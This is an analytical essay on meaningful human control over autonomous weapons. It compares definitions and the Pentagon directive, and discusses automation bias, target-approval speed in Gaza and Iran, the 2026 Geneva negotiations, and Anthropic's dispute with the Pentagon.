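In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, noticed that the armed forces' doctrine was looser. *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Article 36, 2013) quotes a 2011 Ministry of Defence note about a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without asking anyone, and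 considered this legal if the software applied the law of war properly. It expected software that could do this in less than 15 years, by 2026.

Article 36 objected that "human control" on its own rules out almost nothing, because a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. Even the lieutenant who switched on the sentry gun and went to bed controlled it in that sense. The group therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with three requirements:

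- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- **Action.** "Initiating the attack should require a positive action by a human operator."
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

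Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Others adopted the phrase but often left out "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over single attacks. Someone can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a captain who can switch a missile battery on and off controls the battery but may not control any particular shot.

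### Two later definitions and an American phrase

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, started from weapons that armies already use without much controversy. They criticised a stricter proposal from a group of robotics campaigners, who wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off any attack. Nobody has ever been able to call back a stone from a sling. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, proposed three conditions instead:

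1. Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
2. Their knowledge of the target, the weapon and the situation gives them "sufficient information to ensure the lawfulness of the action they are taking".
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, "ensure effective control over the use of the weapon".

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate what these conditions exclude with a person in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without meaningful control. A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but they think he is in control because he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon and the situation. Sparrow used a very similar pilot to show that responsibility can be unclear. Horowitz and Scharre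 and Sparrow can both be right, since a pilot who knows only the label on his screen is in much the same position as the person watching the light bulb.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their definition of such control on philosophical work on free will. Their first condition, "tracking", requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate failure with a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It scored well, but it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. A weapon with a similar flaw could pass its tests and then attack the wrong things as soon as the background changed.

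Their second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for the results. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles but think only the army is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts responsibility but doesn't know about the confusion. No one meets both requirements, so nobody is in control of the weapon.

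By this definition, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary, but not sufficient, for acceptable use of a weapon. That seems right, since control makes it possible to blame the commander but doesn't prevent him from misusing the weapon.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) refers to judgment instead of control. It requires designs that let a weapon's users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Judgment is easier than control to exercise in advance, since an officer can judge hours beforehand that a weapon will be safe to use.

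American officials have often thought the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for defences against drones, who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise each engagement, and calls him "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in 2026 a Pentagon official said a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. But the directive explains how to get autonomous weapons approved, and those need no human in the loop.

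In mid-2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested the update might relax the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

### Four weapons

The definitions are easier to compare when we apply them to particular weapons.

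- **A homing torpedo.** A submarine commander identifies an enemy warship and fires. The torpedo finds the ship by its sound, and in this example he can't call it back.
- **A ship's missile defence.** The captain switches on an automatic gun, which detects and shoots at incoming missiles without asking. An officer can switch it off.
- **A drone that locks on.** The operator picks a truck on the screen, and the software steers the drone into it after the radio link fails.
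- **A loitering weapon.** An officer launches a drone to circle over an area for several hours and attack any military vehicles it finds.

Horowitz and Scharre themselves discuss torpedoes and ship defences, and the American directive's categories cover all four cases fairly directly. Most of the other entries in the table are inferences.

| Weapon | Article 36: control? | Horowitz and Scharre: control? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: control? | Department of Defense: category |
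|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no other ship is near | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's missile defence | Probably, for a short time in a suitable place | Yes | Probably, in open sea | Autonomous, exempt from senior review |
| Drone that locks on | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stays on the right truck | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering weapon | No | Depends on what else is in the area | Depends on the area and the software | Autonomous, needs senior review |

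How a torpedo is classified depends as much on its surroundings as on its machinery. Under the American directive, a weapon that homes in on a target after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely to find only the targets they chose. A crew can easily meet that condition in an empty sea, but in a busy shipping lane the same torpedo might home in on a ferry.

The missile defence is a harder case for Article 36, because nobody takes a positive action before each shot. But the group acknowledged in 2013 that such guns already existed, and that the argument for their legality rests on the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and for how long the guns run. It also said that control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and context. Deciding to shoot down a missile flying straight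 at the ship takes very little thought. Horowitz and Scharre do not object to such systems.

The United States exempts supervised weapons from senior review only if they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks and shoot at objects rather than people. The lieutenant's sentry gun shoots at people, so an American officer would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in an emergency.

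The main disagreement is about the loitering weapon. When the officer launches it, nobody has seen the vehicles it will attack, so she can't have the information about a specific target that Article 36 requires. Horowitz and Scharre require only that she know enough for her use of the weapon to be lawful. She might know enough in a desert where only the enemy has vehicles, but probably not on a road that farmers also use. Under the directive, the weapon counts as autonomous because "military vehicles" is a class of targets rather than a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. The weapon therefore needs more paperwork, but the Pentagon can still approve it.

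### Why operators stop checking

All these definitions assume that the person in control is paying attention and thinking. But people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which is called automation bias. People who supervise an automatic system for a long time also become less vigilant, and may no longer know what it is doing when they suddenly need to intervene.

Early in the Iraq War of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American Hornet, killing all three men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew were the humans in the loop, and they had about a minute to decide. They accepted the wrong classification, thought the missile was heading for them, and fired. A British military inquiry later reported that the US Army trained Patriot crews to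 react quickly and to trust the system.

In the second case the software reported a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. This looks more like lost vigilance, because the people supervising the battery did not realise what the order would do.

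Horowitz and Scharre cite these deaths as a real example of an accountability gap, in which a malfunctioning weapon, not its operator, chose the target. That description fits the Hornet shootdown better than the Tornado one. But both cases fail their third condition, because neither the testing nor the training gave the crews effective control. The crews might also have been more suspicious of the labels if someone had told them how rarely such a label was right. Iraq was firing some ballistic missiles, but its air force did not fly in that war, so almost every aircraft over a Patriot battery was friendly.

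Not checking can be a reasonable response to a good machine rather than a sign of laziness. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations, two of which are wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes. She has to work for about four hours to find each mistake. If the software improves until only two recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, she has to work for about 42 hours to find each one. So the better the machine gets, the more pointless her job feels, even though every mistake she misses may kill someone.

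Airports have a similar problem with luggage screeners, who hardly ever see a real bomb. Some keep them alert by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures. An army could similarly hide known mistakes in its target lists and measure how many its officers catch, but it would have to be very careful to remove every planted mistake before using the lists.

### Lists of targets in Gaza and Iran

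The best-known case of people approving targets that software suggested comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

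If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Most of them were presumably men too, so checking the target's sex would catch few of the errors. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it was lawful.

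Abraham's sources and the military agree that people approved the attacks, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon on either account. They disagree about what the approval involved. The sources were anonymous officers who may have described the worst weeks or units. The military had a strong incentive to describe the rules rather than how tired officers applied them. Records of how long each officer spent on each target would do much to settle the disagreement. If the 20-second figure is accurate, those approvals fall well short of Article 36's requirement for information, and probably of Horowitz and Scharre's too.

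Much less is public about the wars of 2025 and 2026. The United States used AI-powered systems in operations in Venezuela and Iran. NOTUS reports that general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops search large amounts of data for likely targets. Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

That is one attack every 86 seconds. The figure doesn't measure how much attention each attack got, so it doesn't show that people were just pressing a button when a light came on. Sixty teams working in parallel could have spent almost an hour and a half on each target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war. To judge whether people were in control, we would need to know how many people reviewed each target and how often they rejected one.

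Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It isn't clear that AI had any part in choosing the target. A human approver wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistake, because the target would have matched the same outdated database. The approver would have needed a second source, such as a recent photograph of the playground, and time to look at it. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't give the operator more current information.

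### Ten seconds for each attack

Suppose that ten operators must approve 600 attacks in ten minutes. Each operator has 60 attacks to approve in 600 seconds, which leaves ten seconds for each. In general,

t = nT / A

where t is the time for each decision, n is the number of operators, T is the time available and A is the number of attacks. Ten seconds is enough to read a label and look at a picture. It isn't enough to ask whether the people beside the truck are soldiers, or to find out how old the picture is.

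If a proper look takes two minutes, an army has a few ways to provide it:

- It can make fewer attacks. Ten operators can properly check 50 in ten minutes.
- It can find more operators. It would need 120 for all 600 attacks, which is awkward if it bought the machines because it was short of people.
- It can group the targets. If the 600 targets belong to 20 enemy formations, each operator has two formations to consider and five minutes for each.

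Grouping is the most promising of these, and armies already do it. Under the American directive, an operator can select a formation of tanks, and Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several targets. But grouping only works if the targets belong together, as 20 tanks in a column do. Twenty men in different houses are not a group just because software lists them together.

An army that does none of these things can keep the ten-second approvals, which are control in name only, or drop them.

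### Does speed push people out?

Many people expect armies to drop them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some fights, whoever shoots first usually wins.
2. A machine can choose a target and fire in a fraction of a second, while a person needs several seconds at least.
3. So an army that waits for human approval will lose those fights to one that doesn't.
4. Each army expects its enemies to work this out, and removes the approval before they do.

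Horowitz and Scharre share part of this worry. They say armies generally don't want weapons they can't control, but a need to "keep pace with other militaries" could push them to accept more risk. Senator Mike Rounds made a similar point in 2026, telling NOTUS that American policy on military AI had to account for what adversaries were doing.

The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence. A missile detected 15 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. A crew might approve one shot in that time, but not one for each of 20 missiles, which is why navies automated this job decades ago.

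The argument from speed is much weaker for many other attacks. A school or a headquarters will still be in the same place an hour later, so checking what it is doesn't give an enemy the chance to shoot first. In these cases armies mostly want speed so they can hit more targets per day, which is a real advantage. If the Israeli officer's account is correct, he spent 20 seconds on each target because the list was long, not because an enemy weapon was about to strike.

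Speed can also harm the side that gains it, contrary to what the last step assumes. The Patriot crews acted fast and killed their own side's airmen. If two armies both remove human approval, each must accept mistakes that nobody can stop in time, and a fast weapon that misidentifies one target may misidentify many others. A commander therefore has selfish reasons to keep some control, but he may still give it up where enemies shoot quickly, such as in the air or when two armed robots meet in a street.

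### Control by limits set in advance

Someone who can't approve each shot can still decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the lawyer Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets before they launch an autonomous weapon. Peter Asaro disagrees. He thinks a human operator has to decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

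The American directive already includes limits of this kind. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging whether a weapon is under meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment.

Limits can make a very large difference. The number of civilian vehicles that a loitering weapon can expect to meet is roughly

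N = dST

where d is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre in an hour, S is the size of the area and T is the number of hours. Suppose d is 0.05, so one vehicle enters each square kilometre every 20 hours. The software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

| Limits | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres for 6 hours | 30 | 0.6 |
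| 2 square kilometres for 15 minutes | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

The tighter limits cut the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 1,200 without any change to the software. No improvement in the camera is likely to reduce mistakes as much. The officer can set these limits at her desk, with a map and a lawyer, and the weapon can still react at full speed within them.

Tight limits, however, take away much of the reason for having the weapon. An officer who knows that the enemy's vehicles will be in a particular two square kilometres in the next 15 minutes hardly needs a drone that searches. The less she knows, the more useful the drone is, and the more she'll want to widen the limits. A commander who is losing will be under the most pressure to widen them.

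Limits also depend on knowledge that goes out of date. Refugees may enter the area ten minutes after launch, and the officer's decision, however careful, can't be corrected unless someone is watching and can still communicate with the weapon. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation may also cause the weapon to misjudge its position, which can defeat a limit on area but not a simple timer.

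Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that today's commanders could exercise such control just by following procedure. They cite the lawyer Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how well it can follow the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general can sign a form saying she has considered all this and still not understand much of it. She would need training with the actual weapon, including seeing it fail.

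Limits set in advance can keep people in control of fast weapons when the targets are distinctive objects, civilians are rare, and the weapon runs for minutes rather than days, as with a ship's gun at sea. A weapon that searches for people in a town fails the first two conditions, and it meets the third only if someone keeps its run very short. In that setting, a person probably has to look at each target and have time to refuse.

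Setting limits in advance takes very few people. One officer could set them for 10,000 weapons at once. She would meet the tracing condition if she understood the weapons and accepted the blame, and Arendt's man with the push button could meet it too.

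## What have governments agreed to, and what have they refused?

In September 2026, the 128 countries that belong to a United Nations weapons convention agreed on a text that calls for human control of autonomous weapons. In November they met to decide whether to turn it into a treaty, but could agree only to keep working on it until 2028. So the text creates no new legal duties. For now, the limits on autonomous weapons come from the general law of war and from armies' own policies.

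### A convention that one country can block

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines, booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its members regulate each kind of weapon in a separate protocol. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before armies had put such lasers into wide use.

Members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single country objects. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's remark that the convention has produced no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly harsh, because members agreed on another protocol in 2003, though that protocol is about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

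Governments tolerate the consensus rule because it keeps the big military powers in the negotiations. In 1997 many of them agreed to a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may face the same choice between weak rules that cover the main producers and strong rules that leave them out.

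Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 it considered options ranging from a binding treaty to no new measures, but couldn't agree on how to write up the discussion, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023, the convention's members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions, so the experts could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

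The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years for this task, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 such countries, 70 of them members of the convention. Those 70 make up 55 per cent of the membership, which would win a simple majority vote, but a single objection is enough to block a decision.

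### What the September text covers

Under the text, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technical parts "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with deadly results, without any intervention by its operator.

The word "capable" makes the definition broad. In den Bosch explained on the last day that the group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". A sentry gun that can fire on its own therefore seems to meet the definition even when a soldier approves every shot. An army could perhaps keep such a gun outside the definition by not installing the software for firing on its own until it wanted to use it.

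The text excludes weapons that attack a specific target, or a specific group of targets, that people have chosen. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation. The text does cover a weapon if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction. The definition covers a drone that circles for hours looking for "military vehicles", but not one that locks on to a truck its pilot has picked.

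Earlier that week, some delegations had wanted the exception to apply only if people also determined when the target was engaged. The definition could then have covered the drone that locks on, since its software carries out the last part of the attack without the pilot. One delegation objected that what matters is who chooses the target. In den Bosch's explanation rests on the same idea.

Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) criticises the phrase "operating together". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), had referred to a "functionally integrated combination". Sari thinks the earlier phrase covered only parts that a weapon needs in order to work. It would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser and might cover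 any sensor that could help find a target. Nobody could then say in advance which machines in a modern network make up the weapon, since a drone's pictures may guide one gun today and a different gun tomorrow.

This matters because many governments have to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The duty comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the British campaign group Article 36 is named after that provision. If every camera that might feed data to a weapon counts as part of it, government lawyers will have much more to review.

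### What it says about human control

The text requires control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law. According to Human Rights Watch, a draft from the final week called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human could assess whether the use of a weapon was legal. One delegation argued for keeping the requirement because applying the rules on telling civilians from fighters and on limiting harm to civilians takes human reasoning, and because a court has to be able to find out who is responsible if a weapon breaks those rules (United Nations).

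Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, accepted the text but gave its own interpretation in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript. It said that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard, do not require constant, direct control of a weapon, and allow a weapon to act on its own within limits that a person authorised before the mission.

So a government can agree to "human control" and still count limits set in advance as control, though Peter Asaro and Article 36 think such limits are not enough. Turkey's statement doesn't bind other countries, but it shows how little governments had to agree on to accept the same words. Under Turkey's reading, the lieutenant who switches on the sentry gun at dusk and goes to bed might be in control of it, provided he set the limits carefully and the gun was already lawful.

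### What the drafters cut

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to provisions that most countries supported. The table compares earlier drafts with the text the group adopted.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Required | Still required |
| Which law applies | All international law | Only the law of war |
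| Design and development of weapons | Mentioned | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required | Removed |

The last row shows the biggest loss for the Red Cross. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had asked governments to keep these requirements together with a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It argued that the two provisions implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. Part of the idea survives, because in den Bosch says the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. But it is harder for a manufacturer to test whether a weapon's effects "can be understood" than whether the weapon is reliable.

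In den Bosch deleted another paragraph because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. He told delegates on 3 September that some countries couldn't accept "shall" because treaties use it (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). "Should" might have turned duties that countries already had into advice. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

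On the same day, Switzerland called the draft "a minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned that any further cuts could put the whole package at risk. Further cuts followed, and a week later Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Yet neither country blocked the result. This is a predictable effect of consensus. Every country has a veto, but a country that badly wants a text is reluctant to use it, while a country that would be happy with no text can keep asking for changes.

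(The official date of the agreement is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says that the meeting ended early on the 5th. In den Bosch had asked delegates to "stop the clock".)

### What the review conference decided

The September text went to the convention's review conference in November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

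They failed. After talking through the last night, the conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, having agreed only to draw up an instrument by consensus. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the instrument may not be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date.

Reports differ about who was to blame. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names only Russia. They could both be accurate, because only one country has to object to block a proposal, so a government that dislikes it can keep quiet and let another object.

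Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people might see it less favourably. She has a point, because the experts were previously asked to list the parts of a possible instrument and are now asked to write it. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn seems closer to the truth, because any country that opposes a treaty now will still be able to block one in 2028, and by then it may own more of the weapons.

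### Why governments disagree

Governments at the Geneva talks accept that robot weapons must be used within the law of war. They mainly disagree about whether that law is already good enough.

In September Russia's delegate said that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control helps armies to follow the law, but wants each country to choose its own form of control. A promise of human control would then mean almost nothing because, as Article 36 argued in 2013, a government that writes the definition can call almost anything human control.

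The United States also thinks existing law is sufficient. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, American diplomats argued that smarter weapons could spare civilians by hitting targets more accurately, which is close to Ronald Arkin's case for robots. Both countries also want fewer restrictions because they are leading developers of such weapons.

Their legal argument has some merit. An army that releases a weapon it can't aim at fighters is already breaking the law, whether or not the weapon contains any software. But the existing rules are too general to settle how long a sentry gun may run unattended, or how well an officer must understand its software before switching it on. Austria fears that without common rules each country will answer these questions in its own way, and that this will gradually weaken the law.

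China's position is harder to classify. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. In 2018 it proposed banning some autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would affect very little. Among other conditions, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once it had started. Few generals would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover the lieutenant's sentry gun, which can be switched off.

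In 2023, India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It prefers to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Turkey goes further and says the work of the convention's expert group should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

Ukraine has more experience with armed robots than almost any other country. Its officials' policy is to keep people in charge of robots that kill, but they could change it. Ukraine is short of soldiers and fighting a larger neighbour, so it has an obvious reason to avoid promises that its enemy won't make.

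The seven countries behind the treaty proposal would give up much less, since none of them is a leading military power, but their reasons may still be good. Austria says that people must always remain in control, that the technology is developing too fast for more discussion without a clear aim, and that another round of talks won't settle what the last round left open. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was blunter about the problem of speed, saying that "diplomats are very slow."

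Of the groups described here, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the strictest rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It made the case again in October in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). The September text contains no such ban. It restricts weapons that can't comply with the law, so armies remain free to use a weapon against people if they believe it can comply.

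### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution there. In 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons with more than 150 votes in favour. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it.

The resolution is mild. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed that armies must not use any weapon that can't comply with the law of war, a principle that even Russia accepts. It also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". Such resolutions aren't binding, so the vote matters mostly as a measure of opinion.

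The UN General Assembly could go further and adopt a treaty itself. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later. Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same thing in 2028, or sooner. Russia and the United States would probably refuse to join. The treaty might still influence them if their allies refused to buy or host the weapons, but it wouldn't stop either country from building them.

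### The Pentagon's own rule

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a non-exempt weapon before development. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering for the second review, which takes place before the forces may use the weapon. The officials consider matters such as testing, training and legal advice.

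The Pentagon's directive is more specific than the September text, which requires no particular person to sign anything. But it is a much weaker commitment, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country, and President Trump has already ordered an update. The strictness of the approval process also depends on the officials who run it, all of whom serve an administration that may be in a hurry.

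### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a stricter limit than the directive's. It already supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon for use on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons safely, but accepted that countries might one day need them. The company didn't argue that machines must never decide to kill, so its objection, like Noel Sharkey's about sensors, will weaken if the technology becomes reliable enough. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use Claude for either purpose, but that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do.

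The two positions differ in the word "lawful", though they sound close because one side refused to allow something the other said it didn't want. American law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, and the directive provides a way to approve them, so a promise to stay within the law would have left the option open.

At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned how the government had treated a supplier, and neither decided whether an AI model may control a weapon.

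Both sides have a reasonable argument about who should set the limits. Voters didn't elect Amodei, and an army can't easily plan around suppliers that may each have their own rules. But a company knows the faults of its own model better than its customers do, and an engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe doesn't have to build it just because it would be legal. If one company refuses, though, a government can still buy from a competitor, whereas a treaty could bind every supplier in the countries that joined.

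### Do any of these rules keep human soldiers?

None of these rules requires an army to employ human infantry. The September text, the General Assembly's resolution, the directive and Anthropic's conditions all address whether humans become "obsolete" in the sense that no person decides on particular attacks. Even on that point, they mostly call for someone who sets the limits and can answer for the result. They do not address the replacement of soldiers in combat, and the Red Cross's proposals would also allow a force of remotely controlled robots with no humans at the front.

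They don't require armies to keep their human soldiers either. A "responsible chain of command" needs a few commanders, but it doesn't need 50,000 soldiers below them. When governments have made agreements about the size of armies, they have usually wanted smaller ones. In 1992, for example, NATO countries and members of the former Soviet bloc limited the number of troops in Europe because they feared large armies.

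The Geneva convention also excludes riots and similar disturbances within a country. Even if the September text became a binding protocol, it would therefore not apply to a ruler who sent robots to clear protesters from a city square. Human rights law would still forbid a massacre, but governments cut the drafts' references to international law beyond the law of war.

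## Does the need for human soldiers restrain rulers?

The need for human soldiers sometimes restrains rulers. Governments are much more likely to fall when their soldiers stop obeying, as Arendt's argument predicts. But rulers have found enough obedient soldiers to carry out massacres, and it is unclear how much the risk to soldiers discourages foreign wars. Robot soldiers could weaken whatever restraint there is, and most rules about human control would do little to prevent that.

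### When security forces stop obeying

In 2008 the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

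They also recorded whether the government's security forces had defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, not a few desertions. Across 94 nonviolent campaigns, they reported that such defections made success 46 times more likely.

The figure of 46 applies to the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. It can't apply to the chance of success, since 46 times even a 3 per cent chance is more than 100 per cent. If campaigns without defections succeed once for every two failures, campaigns with defections would succeed 46 times for every two failures. Leaving aside partial successes, the chance of success would rise from 33 to about 96 per cent. This is still an enormous effect, but an estimate from 94 campaigns is bound to be rough. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, cites a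 smaller increase of 60 per cent in the probability of success.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Soldiers may bring down a government by defecting, or they may defect because they can see that it is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they couldn't tell which came first, because they looked at each campaign in its peak year. They also couldn't include campaigns that governments crushed at the start. Those missing failures probably make the 53 per cent too high, and they may include many of the cases where obedient soldiers made the most difference.

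Security forces defected in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without mass defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants and other civilians can change sides when soldiers don't, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A ruler with robot soldiers would still depend on those civilians until software could do their jobs too.

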